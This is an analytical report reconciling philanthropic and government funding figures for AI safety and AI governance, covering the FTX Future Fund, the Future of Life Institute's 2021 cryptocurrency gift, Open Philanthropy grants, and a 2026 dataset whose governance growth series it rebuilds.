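The $18.7 million and $20 million totals probably cover the same grants. Nearly half of the fund's grants were for less than $50,000, many of them to students and people changing careers, and a list of named recipients could miss some of these. Grants of that size totaled $2 million across all subjects, enough to explain the difference.

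The $32 million is harder to reconcile with the fund's own count, because it implies another $12 million for AI between mid-June and August, or about $8 million a month, up from an average of about $5 million. The fund expected to make another $25 million in grants soon, but that was for all subjects, and AI had received only 15 percent of the money so far. Either AI received a much larger share of the summer grants, or McAleese counted grants that the fund had filed under other headings. For instance, the fund put $34 million under "effective altruism", and some of that may have paid for training in AI safety.

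The update has a heading for space governance but none for AI governance. Three of its AI examples are plainly technical or educational: $5 million for Ought's research assistant, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell, and up to $490,000 for a summer school in machine learning safety. Together they make up about a third of the $20 million. The clearest policy grant is $1 million over three years to the Federation of American Scientists for work on AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers. The fund doesn't say which heading this grant falls under, and it could fit under AI or economic growth. Another $15 million went to Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own grants on subjects including nuclear weapons policy. Any of that money that went to AI governance would appear in Longview's records but not in the fund's AI total.

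#### Money that went back

McAleese writes that recipients had to return many of this fund's donations made after 11 August 2022, so he stopped his count at the start of that month. He warns that the total could still be too high if the fund never paid some of the earlier grants. The bankruptcy estate had until November 2024 to sue recipients, according to the forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Recipients it had not sued by then were generally safe unless they had agreed to extend the deadline. An estimate of spending rather than awards would need to subtract whatever each grantee repaid.

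Other donors replaced some of the lost money. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to support career changes by people affected by the collapse, and classified it as community building for global catastrophic risks. If the Future Fund never paid a researcher's grant and Open Philanthropy funded the work instead, adding the two databases together would count the funding for that work twice.

### The 2021 cryptocurrency gift

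In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency valued at $665 million. That is about twice Open Philanthropy's total AI safety giving in McAleese's tally. McAleese left the gift out of his chart, where it would have made the other amounts hard to see.

The chart's "Other" category includes a $25 million cryptocurrency donation to the institute. This is probably part of Buterin's gift, which the chart otherwise excludes. The tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show contributions of $670.5 million in 2021, only $5.5 million more than the value of Buterin's gift, and less than $5 million in every other year from 2014 to 2023. These totals are too low to include a separate $25 million donation on top of Buterin's gift.

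#### What the gift turned out to be worth

The institute's accounts show that the gift lost much of its value before it paid for anything. In 2021 the institute sold assets at a loss of $123.6 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* record what happened next:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Contributions recorded in 2021 | 670.5 |
| Loss on sales in 2021 | −123.6 |
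| Net assets at the end of 2021 | 537.1 |
| Investment losses in 2022 | −150.8 |
| Grants to charitable organisations in 2022 | −372.7 |
| Net assets at the end of 2022 | 11.6 |

The table leaves out smaller items such as interest and running costs. The institute had only $2.4 million before the gift, so nearly all of the $274.4 million in losses must relate to Buterin's money. The losses are 41 percent of the $665 million.

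Most of what remained left the institute in 2022, and at least half of it probably went to related bodies. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a grant-search site, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million for the Future of Life Foundation. The profile dates both grants to 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* puts all its grants that year at $26.7 million. The $162.6 million grant must be from 2022, the only year in which the institute gave away that much.

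These transfers can cause double counting when contributions are added up by year. The institute says that it has covered its costs since the gift mainly from its endowment, yet it had only $1.2 million in net assets at the end of 2023, so another organisation must hold most of the endowment. In 2024 the institute received $85,000 from individual and new donors, according to an earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, but its tax return for that year shows $21.1 million in contributions. The most likely explanation is that the other $21 million was Buterin's money coming back from a related body. If so, a total that used the tax returns for both 2021 and 2024 would count that money twice.

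#### How much went to policy work

Only a small part of the gift has visibly reached AI governance so far. In 2021 the institute made three grants worth $13.4 million, according to a copy of its tax return on Intellispect. One of them, $120,000 to The Future Society, was for advocacy on the EU's AI Act. The largest, $10 million, went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for work supporting the institute's mission, so the return does not show how the money was finally used.

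The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) gives $4.4 million as the institute's spending on its own activities. Of this, 15 percent, or $0.66 million, was for advocacy staff (10 percent in the EU and 5 percent in the United States). The report also lists a $450,000 grant to the AI Policy Hub at Berkeley, which trains graduate students in AI policy. It doesn't mention the $372.7 million in the accounts. The five grants it describes total $3.7 million, or 1 percent of that sum, and the largest, $1.1 million, was for conserving biodiversity.

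The records for 2023 are much better. The institute spent $2.16 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy, out of a total of $16.3 million. That covers its work on the AI Act and its campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the report doesn't separate research from lobbying. Its 2023 report also lists 16 grants to other organisations, worth $8.6 million:

| Kind of work | Grants | Amount | Share |
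|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, strict count | Berkeley's AI Policy Hub, The Future Society, Oxford China Policy Lab, Collective Intelligence Project | $1.37 million | 16% |
| Governance only on a generous count | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Center for Humane Technology, AI Impacts | $1.43 million | 17% |
| Technical safety | FAR AI, Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Ought | $4.60 million | 54% |
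| Other | Four grants | $1.19 million | 14% |

The grants and the policy programme together bring the institute's governance spending in 2023 to between $3.5 million and $5.0 million. The total for 2021 to 2023 is $4.8 million to $6.2 million, less than 1 percent of the gift's original value. The strict count also includes some spending on things other than research, since the Berkeley grant is mostly for training.

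The yearly series looks completely different depending on where a compiler counts the money:

| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift counted when the institute received it | 665 | 0 | 0 |
| The institute's grants to other organisations | 13.4 | 372.7 | 9.9 |
| Policy work and governance grants that can be identified | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.5–5.0 |

The last row is the figure to use for AI governance, although it excludes any money that the related foundations or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation passed on to governance groups. It will also grow after 2023, because the Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, almost three times as much as in 2023, partly from the same gift.

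## A 2026 dataset that separates governance from technical grants

Unlike the community totals, *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 LessWrong dataset, lists governance funding separately. It shows $0.4 million for 2018 and $1.5 million for 2020. The figure then rises to $3.6 million for 2021, reaches $10.3 million a year later, and stands at $18.4 million for 2023, compared with $24.6 million for technical safety that year. Its compiler describes the growth in governance funding as 46-fold in five years. The 2023 figure matches public grant records fairly well, but the growth rate is unreliable because the 2018 figure is far too low and the series omits the largest governance grants of the period.

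### How the compiler collected and coded the money

The dataset has 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026, including foundings, papers, laws and grants. The compiler gave each event a year, an actor, a type, a source, a confidence rating and one of 18 "directions", such as interpretability, evaluations or governance. The itemised money totals $763.6 million and comes from only 79 grants. By comparison, Open Philanthropy put its own giving on AI risk at more than 320 grants and $450 million by 2025.

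The amounts come from funders' announcements, annual reports and an existing community database of donations. For some funders the compiler had only yearly totals, which don't name recipients. The $144.04 million of "itemised grants" from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the sum of its yearly totals from 2020 to 2025, so the compiler can't have identified the fund's governance grants individually. The dataset also has no column for recipients, who appear only in the event descriptions, so it is hard to check how the compiler coded a particular think tank.

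The dataset probably places some work that other compilers call governance under other directions. Forecasting and macrostrategy are in a group called foundations and strategy. Field-building is a separate direction with $326.1 million, or 43 percent of all the itemised money. That total covers much more than fellowships and career advice, including the British government's AI taskforce, whose £100 million the compiler converted to about $125 million.

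The compiler warns that the number of events in a direction reflects how much the dataset recorded, not how much happened, and that the searches covered recent years in far more detail than early ones. The funding figures, which are supposed to be a better guide, also depend on what the dataset recorded. They itemise no money for evaluations before 2024, but Stephen McAleese's tally includes $1.2 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2023 to two groups that test models, Apollo Research and the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team.

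The yearly governance series also most likely covers only Open Philanthropy's grants, which would make the 46-fold rise mainly a change in one funder's giving. Governance and technical safety add up to $43.0 million in 2023, and the dataset puts Open Philanthropy's total AI safety giving that year at about $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $42.3 million, so the $43.0 million is too small to include both funders' giving in full.

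The label "technical safety" is unreliable in Open Philanthropy's earlier totals. The dataset lists $1.19 million of technical safety funding from Open Philanthropy in 2015, the size of its single grant to the Future of Life Institute's research round. Between 27 and 43 percent of that round went to governance research. The same line peaks at $81.7 million in 2021. If that figure also covers Open Philanthropy's whole AI portfolio, CSET's renewals make up more than half of it.

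### The starting figure

Open Philanthropy made three grants in 2018 that Muehlhauser marked as more than 90 percent governance:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson Center | AI policy seminars over two years | $400,000 |
| Center for a New American Security | Richard Danzig's outreach on technological risk | $400,352 |
| University of Oxford | Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI | $429,770 |

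The three grants total $1.23 million, three times the dataset's 2018 figure. Each rounds to $0.4 million, so that figure very probably includes only one of them. The Wilson Center grant is the most likely, since Open Philanthropy linked it directly to its "AI policy grantmaking strategy". Dafoe's project has the same focus area in Open Philanthropy's records, but a coder could easily have put it under strategy.

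Danzig's grant could arguably be left out, since Open Philanthropy gave it to him to keep presenting his report *Technology Roulette* to American officials. The other two grants still total $0.83 million, twice the dataset's figure.

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. In 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded $2.1 million in grants that Muehlhauser put in his top band, so 2018 was a low year to start from. The table compares four starting points with the dataset's $18.4 million for 2023.

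| Starting point | Amount | Growth to 2023 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, dataset | $0.4 million | 46 times | 115% |
| 2018, the three grants | $1.23 million | 15 times | 72% |
| 2017, grants in the top band | $2.1 million | 9 times | 44% |
| 2018, the three grants and 35% of the Future of Humanity Institute's package | $5.5 million | 3 times | 27% |

The last row understates growth because it adds a share of a general grant to 2018 and nothing similar to 2023. It still shows how much the growth depends on what the compiler counted as governance spending. Of these figures, 15-fold growth is the most defensible because it uses the funder's own judgement of which 2018 grants were for governance and leaves out the general grants, whose governance shares are mostly guesswork.

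### Where CSET went

The growth series has no figure for 2019, the year of CSET's founding grant. The dataset lists that $55 million grant elsewhere, as the largest governance grant of its era. If the series included it, 2019 would be the peak, at three times the 2023 figure. The 2021 figure of $3.6 million is also too small to include CSET's two renewals that year.

| $ million | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
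|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.4 | left out | 1.5 | 3.6 | 10.3 | 18.4 |
| With CSET counted when awarded | 0.4 | 55.0 | 1.5 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 18.4 |
| With CSET spread through 2025 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 19.6 | 26.3 | 34.4 |

Of the three rows, the third is the best guide to spending. In it, governance funding roughly triples between 2019 and 2023. Leaving CSET out can be reasonable, since this one recipient would otherwise dominate the total, but the series then measures growth only in funding for the other recipients.

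CSET may also explain the compiler's finding that governance funding was high relative to governance research. The comparison divides the number of online preprints by the amount of itemised funding in each direction. A $55 million grant to a center that mostly publishes policy reports would produce this gap by itself, because preprint searches miss most think-tank reports. They would also miss law review articles and books.

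### Rebuilding 2021 to 2023

Open Philanthropy's public records are detailed enough to rebuild most of the series. The table below lists its grants for AI policy, governance, standards and AI policy training. It excludes CSET to make the totals comparable with the dataset's.

| Year | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Wilson Center, pilot of an AI policy training programme | $291,214 | Field-building |
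| 2021 | Center for a New American Security, risks from militarised AI | $101,187 | Research |
| 2021 | Stanford University, AI Index | $78,000 | Research |
| 2021 | Rethink Priorities; Centre for the Governance of AI | Not counted | Research |
| 2022 | Center for a New American Security, AI policy and governance | $5,149,398 | Research |
| 2022 | Rethink Priorities, AI governance research | $2,728,319 | Research |
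| 2022 | Wilson Center, AI policy training | $2,023,322 | Field-building |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment, AI governance research | $597,717 | Research |
| 2022 | Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, AI policy analysis | $444,000 | Research |
| 2022 | Georgetown University, policy fellowship | $239,061 | Field-building |
| 2022 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, AI standards | $210,000 | Research |
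| 2022 | Centre for the Governance of AI, workshop on computing power | $50,532 | Research |
| 2023 | RAND, emerging technology fellowships and research | $5,500,000 | Mixed |
| 2023 | RAND, emerging technology initiatives | $10,500,000 | Mixed |
| 2023 | Centre for the Governance of AI, general support | $3,000,000 | Mixed |

The 2021 total is $0.5 million, against $3.6 million in the dataset. The two uncounted grants would have to total about $3.1 million to close the gap. This is plausible, because the Centre for the Governance of AI received general support in December 2021 and its next such grant was $3.0 million. The two small research grants come from Good Ventures' database, and the training pilot from Good Ventures.

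For 2022, the dataset's $10.3 million falls between the table's total for research, $9.2 million, and its total with training, $11.4 million. The 2023 totals are also close, at $19.0 million in the table and $18.4 million in the dataset. Later revisions may explain the difference. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* notes that the funder updated the grant's amount in July 2024, so the compiler may have used an earlier, lower figure.

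Revisions like this are common. Open Philanthropy first listed the 2022 grant to the Center for a New American Security at $4,816,710, then added $332,688 in an updated record that keeps the grant in the same year. A larger programme of technical alignment projects is listed at $14.5 million in a copy of the database saved before April 2024 and at $16.6 million in Good Ventures' database. Two compilers could therefore use the same source correctly and get different totals for 2022.

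#### RAND and the 2023 figure

RAND received two gifts totaling $16.0 million in 2023, or 84 percent of the table's total for the year, both for its president, Jason Matheny, to use at his discretion. Matheny had been CSET's founding director, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* cites his earlier work, including his time at CSET, as a reason for the first gift. A series that leaves out CSET and includes RAND shows fast growth partly because the funder was backing the same person at a different institution.

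Matheny used the April gift to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists four uses for the October gift: the training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new center for research on China, and the research fund. Two of the four are field-building. The record doesn't divide either gift among its uses, so counting half of each as research is a guess. Half may be too high, since a center on China will study much besides AI.

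The Centre for the Governance of AI has a similar mixture, because it also trains people who want to enter the field. Counting half of its grant as research as well gives $9.5 million for 2023. The results are:

| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's governance series | 3.6 | 10.3 | 18.4 |
| Rebuilt, research only | 0.2 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| Rebuilt, with field-building | 0.5 | 11.4 | 19.0 |
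| Rebuilt, with field-building and research on AI trends | 0.5 | 27.0 | 25.9 |

The dataset's series grows by 79 percent between 2022 and 2023. The rebuilt series grows by 66 percent with field-building included, but research alone barely grows. So most of the apparent growth after ChatGPT's release was money for training people, at least among this funder's awards.

Three of the 2022 grants, worth $9.9 million in total, ran for two or three years: one to the Center for a New American Security, one from Good Ventures to Rethink Priorities, and one from Open Philanthropy for the Wilson Center's training of congressional staff. Spreading them evenly over their terms lowers the 2022 total, including field-building, to $5.6 million and raises the 2023 total to $23.1 million. Recipients' spending therefore probably grew faster than the awards did.

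#### Research on AI trends

The fourth row of the table adds research on how AI is developing. The largest item is a $13.3 million grant to MIT in March 2022 for "AI Trends and Impacts Research". That grant exceeds the dataset's governance total for 2022, so if the dataset includes it, the compiler must have put it in another category. But the grant appears to continue work that Open Philanthropy funded in 2020 with a grant listed as "MIT, for Thompson", which Muehlhauser marked as over 90 percent governance.

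The row also includes grants to Epoch AI of $1.96 million in 2022 and $6.9 million in 2023, and a grant to AI Impacts of $0.36 million in 2022. With these grants, governance funding falls slightly between 2022 and 2023 instead of growing.

This work can reasonably be counted as governance research or excluded. Estimates of how fast computing power will grow inform decisions about which models a government should regulate, and the funder's 2020 definition of governance research explicitly included learning how AI might develop. But the work is mostly economics and statistics, and much of it doesn't examine rules or institutions. A narrow definition of governance research should exclude it, as long as it also excludes the earlier MIT grant from the 2020 figures.

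Whether research on trends counts as governance also affects the comparison with technical work. The saved copy of the database lists 47 grants in the AI focus area in 2022, worth $72.3 million. Governance and policy training make up 15 percent of that, or 37 percent with the research on trends.

#### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and other donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's governance grants are much harder to reconstruct. McAleese's four examples from 2023 total just $1.8 million, and most of that counts as governance only under a broad definition.

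The fund gave away a total of $42.3 million that year. Each 10% of that total that went to governance would add $4.2 million, almost a quarter of the dataset's governance figure for 2023. The fund's contribution could therefore be anything from negligible to the second-largest source of governance money in the period.

The dataset's list of philanthropic donors consists almost entirely of funders concerned with catastrophic risk. It omits Ford, MacArthur, Hewlett and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The McGovern Foundation made $4.45 million in governance grants in 2022. Adding them would raise the dataset's governance total for that year by 43 percent, from $10.3 million to $14.8 million, before counting any other foundation of this kind.

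### What to do with field-building

There is good reason to count field-building separately. A fellowship pays for a person's training, and that person may go on to write governance papers, work in Congress, or join an AI company. Counting the whole fellowship as research therefore overstates how much research donors funded.

In AI governance, field-building was a large part of what donors intended to fund. Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Open Philanthropy did not know at first which policies would help, so it supported academic research, new institutions and "talent pipelines" for people working on the issue. Excluding talent pipelines leaves out part of that strategy. Muehlhauser likewise included scholarships for AI policy careers in his top governance band.

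The funder's current categories don't separate governance from technical work either. Berger and Oehlsen divide the work into three categories. Visibility into AI's capabilities includes threat modelling, safeguards includes both technical safety methods and support for think tanks, and capacity includes fellowships and career advice. A gift like RAND's would fit at least two of these.

Many field-building grants aren't in the AI focus area. Open Philanthropy filed a $4.25 million grant to 80,000 Hours in October 2023 under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", and its two grants to the charity in 2022 total the same amount. The top of the range that Muehlhauser used for earlier grants to 80,000 Hours is 35 percent. Counting that share as governance spending adds about $1.5 million in both 2022 and 2023.

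Counting that whole focus area as AI field-building would be a serious mistake, because it would double the funder's AI total for 2022. The area was then called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", and the saved copy lists $72.5 million of grants for the year, slightly more than for AI. They include $8.9 million for a coworking space at Harvard Square and $4.7 million for a summer programme on rationality.

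The labels have also changed since then. Good Ventures' database now lists a $5 million grant for the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme for students, under "Effective Giving and Careers". A $58,141 grant for a course at the University of Illinois has moved from community growth to AI risk. A field-building total is therefore hard to reproduce unless the compiler saved a copy of the records.

A series on governance research should probably report training in AI policy on a separate line and leave out general career advice and community building. For the grants listed above, that line would be $0.3 million in 2021, $2.3 million in 2022 and, if half of the mixed grants went to training, $9.5 million in 2023.

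### Government money after 2023

The dataset's other main finding about money is that governments overtook philanthropy in yearly funding around 2023. Philanthropy's total over the whole period is still larger, at about $415 million compared with $339 million from governments. The largest public sums are $159.0 million from Britain for its AI taskforce and a later research programme called the Alignment Project, and $74.0 million from ARIA, a British research agency. The rest of the public money is from Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union.

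The date when public funding overtook philanthropic funding depends on counting programme budgets like grants, in full in a single year. Britain's £100 million exceeds the $88 million that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2023, if all of it is counted in that year. But Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* describes the money as secured until 2030. Spread evenly over eight years, it is about $16 million a year. Adding half of a two-year, $20 million programme from the US National Science Foundation brings public money to $26 million in 2023, less than a third of what the two philanthropic funders gave.

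The dataset also lists an annual budget of about £50 million for the British institute that grew out of the taskforce. Using that figure would raise the estimate of public money in 2023 to roughly $73 million, still less than philanthropy. Public funding therefore probably overtook philanthropy in 2024 at the earliest, once other countries had set up their own institutes. Canada's C$50 million covers five years and Australia's A$29.9 million covers four, so counting either in full in the year it was announced would also greatly overstate that year's spending.

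The public total also includes some private money. The compiler notes that the Alignment Project overlaps with money from OpenAI and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and that Open Philanthropy funded a quarter of the National Science Foundation's programme. Subtracting these contributions would lower the government total, but not enough to change the trend.

Little of this money affects the governance series, because the compiler put most of it under field-building, evaluations and robustness. But the national institutes test models partly so that governments can decide what to require of companies, and much of their work would count under the wider definition of technical AI governance. Adding Britain's commitment would raise the dataset's 2023 governance figure from $18.4 million to $143.4 million if the commitment is counted in full when announced, or to $34.0 million if it is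 spread over the years to 2030.

A series that counts only philanthropy still measures what donors gave, but it becomes a poor measure of the size of the field. A fall in donations after 2023 could mean that governments had taken over some of the costs. Grants from government bodies to think tanks and universities would need a separate line from the institutes' running costs.

The estimate of philanthropy's share before 2023 is probably too high as well. The only public money on the compiler's list comes from safety institutes and dedicated technical programmes. The list omits ordinary research council grants to law, economics and political science departments, which can fund research on AI regulation that has no connection to the AI safety community.
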